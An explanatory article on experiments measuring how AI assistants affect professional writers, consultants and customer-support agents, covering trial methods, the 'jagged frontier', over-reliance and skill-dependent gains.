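# Randomized trials of AI with professional workers and the uneven frontier of AI usefulness

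## How the trials work and what the jagged frontier means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in answer to written instructions. Since 2020 economists and management researchers have studied how using one affects the time people take to do their work, the quality of the result, and which workers gain most. Three early studies shaped most of the later debate. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed customer-support agents while their company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and found that the agents resolved more problems per hour. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) to professionals doing writing tasks in early 2023. The professionals worked faster and their writing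 got better grades. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 to management consultants, who did better on eighteen tasks and worse on one.

Newer models long ago replaced all three. By June 2026, the programmers tracked in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) were using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are several generations newer. The sizes of the early gains and losses are specific to the models of that time. The methods and the idea of an uneven frontier, which came out of the consultant study, have held up better.

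### Measuring what AI changes

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a chatbot helps its staff write funding proposals. In a randomized trial, chance decides which staff get the chatbot. Comparing staff who already use one with those who don't could mislead, because the keen users may be better writers to begin with.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 writers first write a proposal without AI and average 4.0 on a seven-point scale. This is the baseline test. A computer then randomly picks 50 of them to write a second proposal with a chatbot, while the other 50, the control group, write theirs without it. The AI group now averages 5.0 and the control group 4.2. The treatment effect, the difference in outcome between people given AI and comparable people without it, is 0.8 points. The AI group improved by a full point over its baseline, but 0.2 points of that would have come without AI, perhaps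 through practice or an easier topic.

Random assignment may have put slightly better writers in one group, so the estimate has a margin of error. If the grades have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.6 points, the effect is half a standard deviation. Expressing effects in this unit lets researchers compare studies with different grading scales. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Because that range excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant. An interval that includes zero does not prove that AI made no difference, since the study may have been too small to tell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of research, recommends a much stricter threshold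 than the customary one for new claims, because early results in a young field set precedents.

Percentages and percentage points are also easy to confuse. A fall in correct answers from 80% to 60% is a drop of 20 percentage points, or 25 percent. The consultant study describes one result as "19% less likely" in its abstract and as 19 percentage points in the body of the paper.

The results depend heavily on who grades the work. Noy and Zhang had three experienced professionals grade each piece without knowing whether its writer had access to AI. The correlation between two graders' marks for the same piece was only 0.44, so a single grade is a noisy measure and the findings depend on averages over many pieces. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also used blind grading. Participants can't be blinded because they know whether they have a chatbot, so some of any effect may come from the novelty.

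In a preregistered trial, researchers publish which outcomes they will measure and their main analyses before they see the data, so they cannot try twenty measures and report only the one that worked. Both the writing study and the consultant study were preregistered, but the consultant study's registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The frontier is therefore the researchers' interpretation of group comparisons that they had planned in advance.

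Even a well-planned trial can be distorted when people drop out or ignore their assignment. In the writing study, 11% of the AI group dropped out, compared with 6% of the control group. If the people who left were the ones who had trouble using ChatGPT, the results would overstate its benefits. Noy and Zhang could check this because they had everyone's grade on a first task done without AI, and their results held up. Not everyone followed their assignment, either. In the AI group, 80% chose to use ChatGPT, but so did between 10% and 20% of the control group.

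For this reason, researchers distinguish the effect of access from the effect of use. If only 40 of the charity's 50 writers had opened the chatbot, the average gain of 0.8 points across all 50 would have come from those 40. The effect of use would then be 0.8 points divided by the share of writers who used the chatbot (40/50), or 1.0 point. This calculation assumes that access has no effect on writers who never open the chatbot.

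### Paid tasks, company experiments and live rollouts

Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants did assignments of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and each got $10 plus up to $14 more for quality. Researchers have tight control in this design because everyone in an occupation does the same tasks under the same rules. It is good for testing whether AI caused a difference on those tasks, but much less informative about AI's effect on a whole job. Noy and Zhang point out that a short prompt could describe each of their assignments completely, and that none required knowledge of a particular company or precise facts. They expected the direct gains in the wider economy to be somewhat smaller than in the experiment.

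An experiment inside a firm comes closer to real work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to test 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below managerial rank. Senior staff designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' usual assignments, and results counted towards the annual bonus. After a baseline task, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in how to instruct it. The company's platform recorded every prompt and reply. Such an experiment can show how AI affects the work of skilled people with something at stake. But the client was fictional, the researchers chose the tasks, and the participants were early in their careers at a single firm that rewards quality within a deadline more than speed. The experiment also provides little evidence about projects that run for months,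 in which consultants decide for themselves which parts to hand to the AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the staggered rollout of an AI assistant in live work. Managers decided which agents got the assistant and when, so the study was not a randomized trial, though writers on AI often list it as one. Access spread over months because only two people were available to train the agents and the company had capped its budget. Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 had the assistant at some point. Before they got it, these agents already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it.

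To deal with such gaps the researchers compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If agents who get the assistant go from 20 chats a day to 25, while agents still waiting for it go from 18 to 20, the estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 chats. The full version fits an equation to every agent in every month:

outcome = the agent's usual level + the level common to all agents that month + an adjustment for time in the job + β × access + chance variation

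Access is 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 if not, and β is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The method removes any lasting difference between agents. It assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the assistant, which would be false if, for example, managers gave earlier access to agents who were just about to improve. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when the first person on an agent's team got access, which depends less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The gains were at least as large as in the original analysis.

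The company had run a small randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. But the researchers had no data on its control group, so they had to compare the agents who got the assistant with all the others who had not. The rollout was not randomized, but it involved real customers and ordinary working conditions, and it lasted long enough for the researchers to watch people learn.

Random assignment is also possible in live work. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which in early 2024 randomly assigned 5,940 fairly new support agents to work with or without an AI assistant for four weeks. The experiment covered about 2.56 million chats, and managers did not choose which agents got the assistant. Agents with access to the assistant used its suggestions in only about 22% of chats, and 18% of these agents never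 used them.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that AI help "improves performance for some tasks but worsens it for others", even within one piece of work. They call the line between these two kinds of task the jagged technological frontier. The line does not follow people's sense of difficulty, so an experienced consultant may find tasks on either side of it about equally hard. In 2023, the models were good at generating ideas and bad at basic arithmetic, the reverse of what most people expect from a computer.

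The definition compares workers who have AI with similar workers who do not, but the researchers sorted their tasks before the experiment by testing the model. A task counted as inside the frontier if GPT-4 could produce useful, high-quality work from straightforward prompts. For the task outside the frontier, they built a business case on which GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even with the instructions and all the files. The two criteria can give different results for the same task. A worker who recognizes a bad answer loses only a little time, so a task can be beyond the AI's ability without the AI harming the worker's performance.

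A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of problems on which developers score a model by itself. The score doesn't measure how well a person would have done alone or what the person does with the model's answer. Hua was able to compare scores with work because a US export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. When they had Fable 5, the share of their code changes that went into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the result neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out.

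These developers already merged about 93% of their changes, and they nearly always approved the changes themselves, so the measure had little room to change. The trial also compared two strong models and had no group working without AI. Still, the result is a fair reason not to assume that higher benchmark scores mean more finished work.

Whether AI can help or harm on a given task depends on what the AI and the person would each have done alone.

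| | AI alone succeeds | AI alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone succeeds | No change in the result, though perhaps a faster one | Harm if the person accepts the AI's answer; no change if the person keeps their own |
| Person alone fails | Help if the person accepts the AI's answer; no change if the person rejects it | Usually no change; help only if the two together find what neither would alone |

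Harm arises mainly in the top right cell, where workers over-rely on AI by accepting output they could have found to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies the term "over-reliance" to any acceptance of incorrect advice, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves it for people who had the right answer and gave it up. The narrower definition fits the table better, because someone who would have been wrong anyway loses nothing by accepting incorrect advice.

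A little arithmetic shows how the cells add up. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the AI would be right, and *b* the share in which only the person would be. If people accept the AI's answer in a fraction *p* of the cases in *a* and a fraction *q* of those in *b*, and nothing changes in the other two cells, then

change in the share of correct answers = *a* × *p* − *b* × *q*

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a person and an AI working separately would both be right in 50, only the AI in 20, only the person in 20, and neither in 10. Each scores 70% alone. If the person accepts three quarters of the AI's answers, regardless of whether those answers are right, the person gains 15 cases, loses 15 and stays at 70%. If the person could always tell good answers from bad, the score would rise to 90%.

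People seem to be much nearer the lower figure. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they followed the wrong advice about 61% of the time. At those rates, the imaginary group would gain about two cases in a hundred. On a task chosen so that the AI is nearly always wrong and most people are right, *a* is close to zero, *b* is large, and the same habits produce a clear loss.

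A trial measures only the net effect of AI across a group. No consultant can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so the researchers cannot know which of those who went wrong with GPT-4 would have been right alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also note that a new model can bring a task inside the frontier, and a loss measured with the old model then no longer applies to that task.

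## Professional writers: AI takes over the first draft

Of the three early studies, the writing experiment has the simplest design and unusually detailed records of how people used the chatbot. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. They averaged about ten years in their occupations, and each did two tasks typical of their work. Examples in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* include a cover letter for a grant application, an email about a reorganization, and a plan for deciding which customers should get push notifications.

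Between the two tasks, Noy and Zhang had a randomly chosen half of the participants sign up for ChatGPT, showed them how it worked, and told them they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an online document editor, so that both groups had the same hassle of signing up for a tool. Fewer than 5% of the second group went on to use Overleaf.

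Some participants earned $1 for every point on the seven-point grading scale. Others earned the same plus $3 for any text graded 6 or 7, which gave them a reason to aim higher than adequate work. These two groups made up 80% of the participants, and their results were almost identical. The other 20% had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task.

### Less time and higher grades

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 17. Noy and Zhang estimate the saving at 11 minutes, or 40%, after adjusting for differences on the first task. Grades averaged about 4.5 with access to ChatGPT and 3.8 without it, which they report as an 18% rise in quality.

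That second percentage depends on where the grading scale starts, because a grade has no natural zero. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, every grade would have been a point lower and the same gap would have come to about 26%. Measuring the gap in standard deviations avoids this problem. In Noy and Zhang's working paper of March 2023, with 444 participants, people with ChatGPT took 0.83 standard deviations less time and got grades 0.45 standard deviations higher. In the version published in *Science*, with all 453 participants, the differences were 0.75 for time and between 0.41 and 0.45 for grades, depending on the calculation.

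In the group with the fixed 15 minutes, which held effort constant, access to ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations, but the group had only about 90 people and the result was not statistically significant. After the second task, Noy and Zhang also showed some of the ChatGPT group the text they had written for the first task and let them redo it with ChatGPT. About 19% replaced their own text outright and another 17% used ChatGPT to edit it. These participants had already finished the task, so they presumably thought ChatGPT would improve the text.

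### Very little editing

In the working paper, participants reported that without ChatGPT they spent about a quarter of their time planning, half writing a rough draft and a quarter editing. With ChatGPT, the share spent drafting fell by more than half and the share spent editing more than doubled. Because the whole task also took less time, drafting fell from roughly 13 minutes to about 4.

Most of them did little editing. The researchers saved a copy of each text every minute, which showed when a large block of text was pasted in and what the writer changed afterwards. In the published version, 33% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. Those who said they had edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and most of them for two minutes or less. Typically they filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence.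 The working paper had put the unedited share at 68%, but it also found that people spent only about three minutes on the text after pasting. The participants' own estimates imply more than eight minutes of editing. Perhaps they counted the time they spent reading the draft, which wouldn't show up in the saved copies.

Noy and Zhang used these records to ask whether ChatGPT had replaced the writers' effort or complemented their skill. If it had complemented their skill, people would have spent time improving the draft, and the finished text would have been better than what ChatGPT wrote alone. They found no sign of either. The time people spent on the text after pasting was unrelated to their grade. That is weak evidence by itself, since the people with the worst drafts may have worked on them longest. But the graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output, and the participants' texts did no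 better on average, so the typical participant added little or nothing to the draft's quality.

The working paper concluded that ChatGPT mostly substitutes for effort, which could reduce demand for workers. The published version is more cautious. A tool that writes an acceptable draft by itself could make a writer redundant or let the writer finish more work, and an experiment with two short tasks can't show which will happen.

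The trial also did not test whether people wrote any better afterwards without the chatbot. Later experiments suggest mixed effects. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but the gap persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning from examples* that practice with an AI writing tool can improve people's later unaided writing, because the tool supplies good examples at the right moment.

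### Weaker and stronger writers

With ChatGPT, people who had low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while people who had high grades kept them. Both groups finished about 10 minutes sooner.

Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because a low first grade can result from a bad day. Even in the control group, which didn't have ChatGPT, writers who scored one point higher on the first task scored only 0.41 points higher on the second, on average. In the ChatGPT group, that gap was just 0.14 points, so most of the original differences between writers' grades had disappeared.

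Someone who got a 2 on the first task could expect about 3.1 on the second without ChatGPT and about 4.3 with it, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Someone who got a 6 could expect a little under 5 either way. This fits with how little people edited, since people who submit much the same chatbot text should get much the same grade. The strongest writers happened to be about as good as GPT-3.5 at these tasks, so using it barely changed their grades. A better model would presumably have raised their grades too, if they had left its text alone.

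Noy and Zhang found no evidence that ChatGPT was more useful to people who have good ideas but struggle to write them down. They tested for this using participants' own ranking of their skills and the gap between graders' marks for writing and overall marks. Participants who were relatively poor at writing were also no more willing to pay for ChatGPT than the rest, who valued a subscription at about 0.5% of their monthly salary.

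### Use at work and the limits of the tasks

Two weeks after the experiment, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their jobs in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months the figures were 42% and 27%, so the gap had hardly changed, from 16 to 15 percentage points. A short introduction was evidently enough to get some people started, which suggests that few professionals had tried the tool by early 2023.

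Participants who used AI in their jobs found it somewhat less useful there than in the experiment, rating it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.4. About a third of those who did not use it said it was no help in their job, usually because their writing depended on facts about particular customers or products. The experiment did not include such writing because its tasks were self-contained.

The lack of fact-checking is probably the more serious gap. Noy and Zhang considered tasks that required accurate research, but checking every claim in the answers would have exceeded their budget for graders. The graders read each text as if they had come across it at work, so they could have missed a made-up claim that was stated confidently. They gave separate marks for writing, content and originality, and all three rose by similar amounts. The content may have been better, or fluent prose may have made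 the graders think better of it, and there is no way to tell which from the trial.

Checking ChatGPT's claims also takes time, and a writer who spent 11 minutes on it would lose the entire average saving. Noy told MIT News that people in real jobs also have to spend time writing the prompts. According to the published paper, the bonuses encouraged participants to write good generic text quickly. An employee hoping for promotion may prefer to be seen working hard or to develop a recognizable style, and ChatGPT helps less with those goals.

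### Trials with newer models

Later trials mostly confirm that AI improves the quality of professional writing, but their results differ on whether it saves time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that AI reliably makes writing faster but that better quality is not guaranteed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), the later trial most like the writing experiment, found almost the reverse. It randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models released over several years. The participants wrote reports, strategy memos and analyses, which experienced professionals graded. Across all the models, AI raised grades by 0.60 points, or 0.34 standard deviations, a little less than in the writing experiment.

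The people with AI finished 101 seconds sooner on average, on tasks that took about 27 minutes. The margin of error runs from nearly 6 minutes faster to more than 2 minutes slower, which rules out a saving of 11 minutes. The two trials can't be used to compare old and new models directly, because the tasks were different and by 2025 more people in a control group may have used chatbots without saying so.

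Merali also emphasizes an 81% rise in earnings per minute, but a few very fast finishers can raise this average a lot even if the average time doesn't fall. Suppose two people each earn $15 for a task that takes them 20 minutes, or $0.75 a minute. If one now takes 5 minutes and the other 35, the average time is still 20 minutes, but they earn $3.00 and $0.43 a minute, and the average has more than doubled to $1.71. The 81% is also relative to a baseline from a statistical model. The raw average rose 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute.

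Merali also estimates that each year of model progress cuts the time for a task by 8%. But Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the estimate partly measures the difference between having AI and not having it. Among AI users alone, those with larger models were not significantly faster.

At IG, a British online trading company, the time savings were much larger. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that randomly assigned which employees could use the company's own AI tool to plan and write an article for its website. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports that planning took an average of 23 minutes with AI and 63 without, while writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. However, only 78 people took part.

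Studies in law and translation offer some evidence that better models improve quality further. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Michigan Law (2025) describes a later trial in which 127 law students did six tasks, such as a client email and a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that draws on legal sources. Both tools clearly improved the work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), a trial with 300 professional translators, found that the translators' grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model.

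Merali's 2025 trial also partly fills the gap left by the missing fact-checks. In some of its tasks, participants had to find exact figures in two long International Monetary Fund reports, or correct a junior analyst's draft that misstated them. Merali groups these with other tasks that need several steps and outside tools, such as making a project chart. AI raised grades on this group by 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.82 points on self-contained analysis and writing. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and participants had plain chatbots without the tools that current models can use, but it is in the direction Noy and Zhang expected.

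In the same trial, Merali also had graders mark the models' own answers to the self-contained tasks, with no human involved. The weakest models scored around 3.5 and the best above 6, but the people using them averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. People therefore did better than a weak model working alone and considerably worse than a strong one. Merali concludes that people's edits pulled good drafts down towards their own level. However, the averages would look similar if many people had made little use of the AI's text, and participants rated their own use at only 3.6 out of 5.

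Distrust may be one reason people spoil a good AI draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and Lee (2025) paid people with relevant expertise to edit scientific abstracts for an imaginary conference. The abstracts written by AI needed very little revision to become about as acceptable as those written by people. But how much the participants edited an abstract depended largely on whether they thought an AI had written it, and less on how good it was.

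Another reason is not knowing what a good text looks like. The experiment at IG included web analysts, who normally write the articles; marketing specialists, who do related work; and technology specialists, such as software developers. With AI, their average grades out of 5 were as follows:

| | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article plan | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
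| Finished article | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

All three groups planned about equally well, but the technology specialists fell behind in writing the article. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) attributes this to the specialists' editing. Interviews showed that they treated the article like technical documentation. They cut it below the length that ranks well in search engines and removed the calls to action. One data scientist admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

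Candelon and Bojinov's own account suggests that writing the article was inside the frontier, although they describe it as outside. If the specialists' edits made the text worse, the AI had already written a better article than the one they submitted, which puts the task inside the frontier by the test used in the consultant study. Noy and Zhang's participants avoided making the AI's text worse by hardly editing it, which worked because nobody checked their facts and GPT-3.5 wrote about as well as the best of them.

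## Customer-support agents: AI passes on what the best agents do

Noy and Zhang's participants used a general-purpose chatbot, but the customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had a more specialized assistant. Its developer had trained it on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the company's best agents. The researchers could therefore ask whether AI can learn good workers' habits and pass them on to their colleagues.

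The agents answered questions by text chat for a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States. Nearly nine in ten worked outside the country, mostly in the Philippines. The questions ranged from forgotten passwords to how to deduct child support from an employee's wages. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

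During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to relevant pages of the company's technical documents. Only agents saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. If the model had too little data on a problem, it suggested nothing. Agents took a three-hour online course before getting access and had no further training in using the tool.

### How the researchers estimated the gain

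The agents who got the assistant were already resolving more problems an hour than the others. After they got it, their rate rose from 2.0 to 2.5. That rise overstates the assistant's effect, because agents also improve with practice and the mix of questions changes over the year, for example at tax time.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed these other influences in stages. When they allowed for the month, the agent's location and the head start of the group that got access, the assistant appeared to add 0.47 resolved problems an hour. Comparing each agent with their own earlier results lowered the estimate to 0.37. Allowing for the improvement that usually comes with each month in the job lowered it again to 0.30, which is 15% of the average before access (95% confidence interval about 12% to 19%).

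Besides equal trends in the two groups, the method assumes that agents did not change how they worked because they knew the assistant was coming. Some features of the job make these assumptions more believable. The system sent each chat to whichever agent was free, so managers could not steer easy questions to agents with the assistant. Managers also split each team across training sessions so that enough agents were left to answer customers. Scheduling therefore determined much of when agents got the assistant, though the head start shows that other factors also affected the timing.

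One way to test for equal trends is to look at chats just before agents got access. If managers had picked people who were about to improve, their chats would probably have been getting shorter already. In the researchers' month-by-month and chat-by-chat estimates, differences in chat length before access stayed within a minute of zero, and most were too small to tell from chance. Once agents had the assistant, their chats abruptly became about four minutes shorter.

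Another check addresses a weakness in the standard calculation, which partly compares agents who get the assistant later with agents who already have it. If the early group is still improving because of the assistant, the later group's gain looks too small. Four newer methods that avoid this comparison give gains of 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour, or roughly 11% to 29%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results similar, and all clearly exceed zero. But the largest is more than twice the smallest, so the 15% is better read as one estimate from a fairly wide range.

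The estimate also depends on other choices. The estimated gain was 0.55 when the researchers used the date the first person on a team got access, mainly because the share of problems solved rose more under this method. It was 0.25 when they gave more weight to agents who handled more chats, which suggests that busier agents benefited less. The main result uses data from only 2,163 of the 5,172 agents because the subcontractors who employed many agents did not consistently record whether a problem was solved.

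Only a small pilot in the rollout was randomized, and its control group is missing from the data. The 22 agents who got the assistant in the pilot resolved 0.20 more problems an hour than expected based on agents without it, and their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter. Because the group was so small, the confidence interval for the gain in problems resolved is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.37 an hour.

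### Shorter chats and more of them at once

Across the whole rollout, the assistant shortened the average chat by 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%, and agents handled about 15% more chats per hour. The second change is larger because agents can work on several chats at once, and the suggested replies apparently let them take on more at the same time.

Quality hardly changed on average. Agents solved 82% of problems before they had the AI, and the share rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction, measured by asking randomly selected customers whether they would recommend the agent, stayed the same. Agents therefore resolved more problems mostly because they worked faster.

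Some later texts cite slightly different figures. In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at nearly 14% and the gain for the weakest agents at about 35%. The 15% average is from the version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

### Gains by skill and experience

The researchers measured skill by ranking agents against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the rankings over three months and divided the agents into fifths. They also grouped agents by how long they had been in the job when they got the assistant. The table shows the extra problems resolved per hour in each group.

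| Skill before access | Extra per hour | Time in the job at access | Extra per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents and indistinguishable from zero for the most skilled and the most experienced. The three middle skill groups gained about the same, so the gain doesn't decline steadily with skill, although people often describe it that way. The researchers controlled for experience when comparing skill groups and for skill when comparing experience groups, so the two also seem to matter separately.

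Weaker and newer agents became faster, solved a larger share of problems, and had more satisfied customers. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they solved a smaller share of problems and their customers were less satisfied. These declines were small but statistically significant, and Ni and colleagues found a similar decline in quality among Alibaba's best-rated agents. The assistant may have distracted the top agents, or they may have accepted adequate suggestions when they would previously have written something better.

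As in the writing trial, agents who rank low may have had a bad few months and would have recovered anyway. Averaging over three months reduces this problem. The researchers also checked whether the top third of agents got worse after getting the assistant, as they should have if luck explained their ranking. Output rose in all three thirds, but the check is rough because agents' output tends to rise with experience, with or without AI.

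New agents' output rose much faster with the assistant. They started at about 1.8 resolved problems an hour. Those without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start got there in two months and passed 3 after five months. Agents who got it in their fifth month improved slowly until then and much faster afterwards. These are simple averages, so they also depend on which agents quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the results "learning curves" because agents with the assistant may just be sending its replies.

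### Evidence that good habits spread

The researchers' explanation is that the AI passes on the best agents' skills. These agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. They also know how to calm an angry customer. Such skills are hard to write down as rules, but a model can learn them from enough examples of chats that went well or badly. It then suggests similar replies to everyone. Weaker agents gain more from this because the best agents already do most of what it suggests.

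If the assistant passes on what the best agents do, weaker agents should start to write more like them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. For example, "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68. After agents got the assistant, their chats became less like their earlier ones, and the change was larger for weaker agents. The similarity between chats by the top and bottom fifths of agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, while it stayed at 0.55 among agents without the assistant.

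That fits the explanation, but it would also happen if everyone copied from the same source, whatever that source had learned from. Customers' questions may have changed too, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Some of the weaker agents' gains may also have come from better English. Google's language model Gemini rated how much each agent wrote like a native speaker of American English, on a five-point scale. With the assistant, the ratings rose by 0.25 points for agents in the Philippines and 0.16 for those in the United States.

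Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more. On average, agents used 38% of them, either copying the text or typing something very close to it. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month resolved 0.21 more problems an hour, while the fifth who followed the most resolved 0.43 more. Agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed more may have differed in other ways, or the suggestions may have suited them better. Even agents who followed few suggestions resolved about 10% more problems an hour, perhaps because they used the links to documents or took ideas from suggestions without copying them.

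Agents who were sceptical at first used more of the suggestions over the following months, which suggests they found them useful. However, the most skilled agents increased their use just as fast, although they gained little or nothing in output and the quality of their work fell somewhat. They may have relied on the AI slightly too much, accepting passable replies because writing better ones takes effort.

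### What happened when the tool went down

The assistant occasionally stopped working for between a few minutes and a few hours. One morning in September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and almost every chat went without suggestions. These outages let the researchers test whether agents had learned anything. If agents had only been copying its suggestions, their chats should have gone back to their old length during the outages.

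When the assistant was down, chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before agents got it. Agents were not much faster during outages in their first month or so with the assistant, but they were after three months. Those who had followed many suggestions from the start kept their speed during outages, while those who had followed few did not become faster. The researchers conclude that agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. Before they had the assistant, agents relied on a weekly session with a manager, who often told them only that their numbers were poor.

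The estimates are too noisy to show how much agents learned. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and it would be strange if losing it made agents faster still. The chats during outages may have been easier. Some agents also kept receiving suggestions during an outage, depending on when they had logged in or which server they used. In this comparison, chats had already become about two minutes shorter before agents got the assistant, so part of the later fall may continue that trend. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, not whether the agent solved the problem.

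Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, write that during outages these workers still did better than people who had never used the system. The published analysis supports a narrower claim, because it leaves out agents who never got the assistant and compares chats during outages with chats from before agents had it.

A study of a different tool makes it more plausible that agents learn something lasting from AI. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues, 2025) followed the staggered rollout of AI feedback at a financial company's call center. The feedback guided agents' training, and the time they took to handle a call fell by 10%.

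### Why moderately rare problems gained most

A model usually does best on problems that appear often in its training data, so the assistant might help most with common questions. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini sort the chats by topic. Two topics, payroll and taxes, and account access, made up half of all chats and formed the first group. Three more groups held the topics covering the next 25% of chats, the next 15% and the last 10%. Separately, the researchers sorted topics by how often each agent had dealt with them. The table shows how much shorter chats became with the assistant.

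| | Most common | Fairly common | Fairly rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics by how common they are overall | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.8% |
| Topics by how often the agent had met them | 10.0% | 10.3% | 11.9% | 14.2% |

Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so a good suggestion saves little time. An agent may never have seen a fairly rare problem and would have to search for the answer, but the model has learned from thousands of agents' chats and has probably come across the problem often enough to suggest one. For the rarest problems, the model also has few examples to draw on.

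The second row of the table is the better test of this explanation. Some topics are common in the company's chats but new to a particular agent, so the researchers could compare topics on which the model had similar amounts of data but the agents had different amounts of practice. The less practice an agent had, the more time the assistant saved. The benefit depends on how much better the model's answer is than the one the agent would have found alone, not only on how accurate the model is.

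The smaller gain for the rarest topics is less certain, because the difference between 13.6% and 11.8% is not large compared with the margins of error. The topic labels are also rough. When three people sorted a sample of 100 chats by topic, all three agreed on only 30% of them. At least two agreed on 75%, and for those chats Gemini chose the majority's topic about two thirds of the time. Labeling errors would tend to make real differences between topics look smaller.

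### Customers' tone and staff turnover

Support agents deal with a lot of abuse, and customers in these chats sometimes swore or typed in capitals. Customers wrote more kindly to agents who had the assistant. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of each message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and customers' average score rose by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. The agents' own tone was already very positive and barely changed. Requests to speak to a manager, which often mean a customer has lost confidence in the agent, fell by about a quarter.

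The developer had trained the assistant to prefer sympathetic replies, which may explain part of the change. Customers may also have been calmer because agents solved their problems sooner. Yet customers gave the same satisfaction ratings as before, despite their kinder tone. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long randomized experiment with 138 agents in which Ni and colleagues also found that AI suggestions improved customers' tone.

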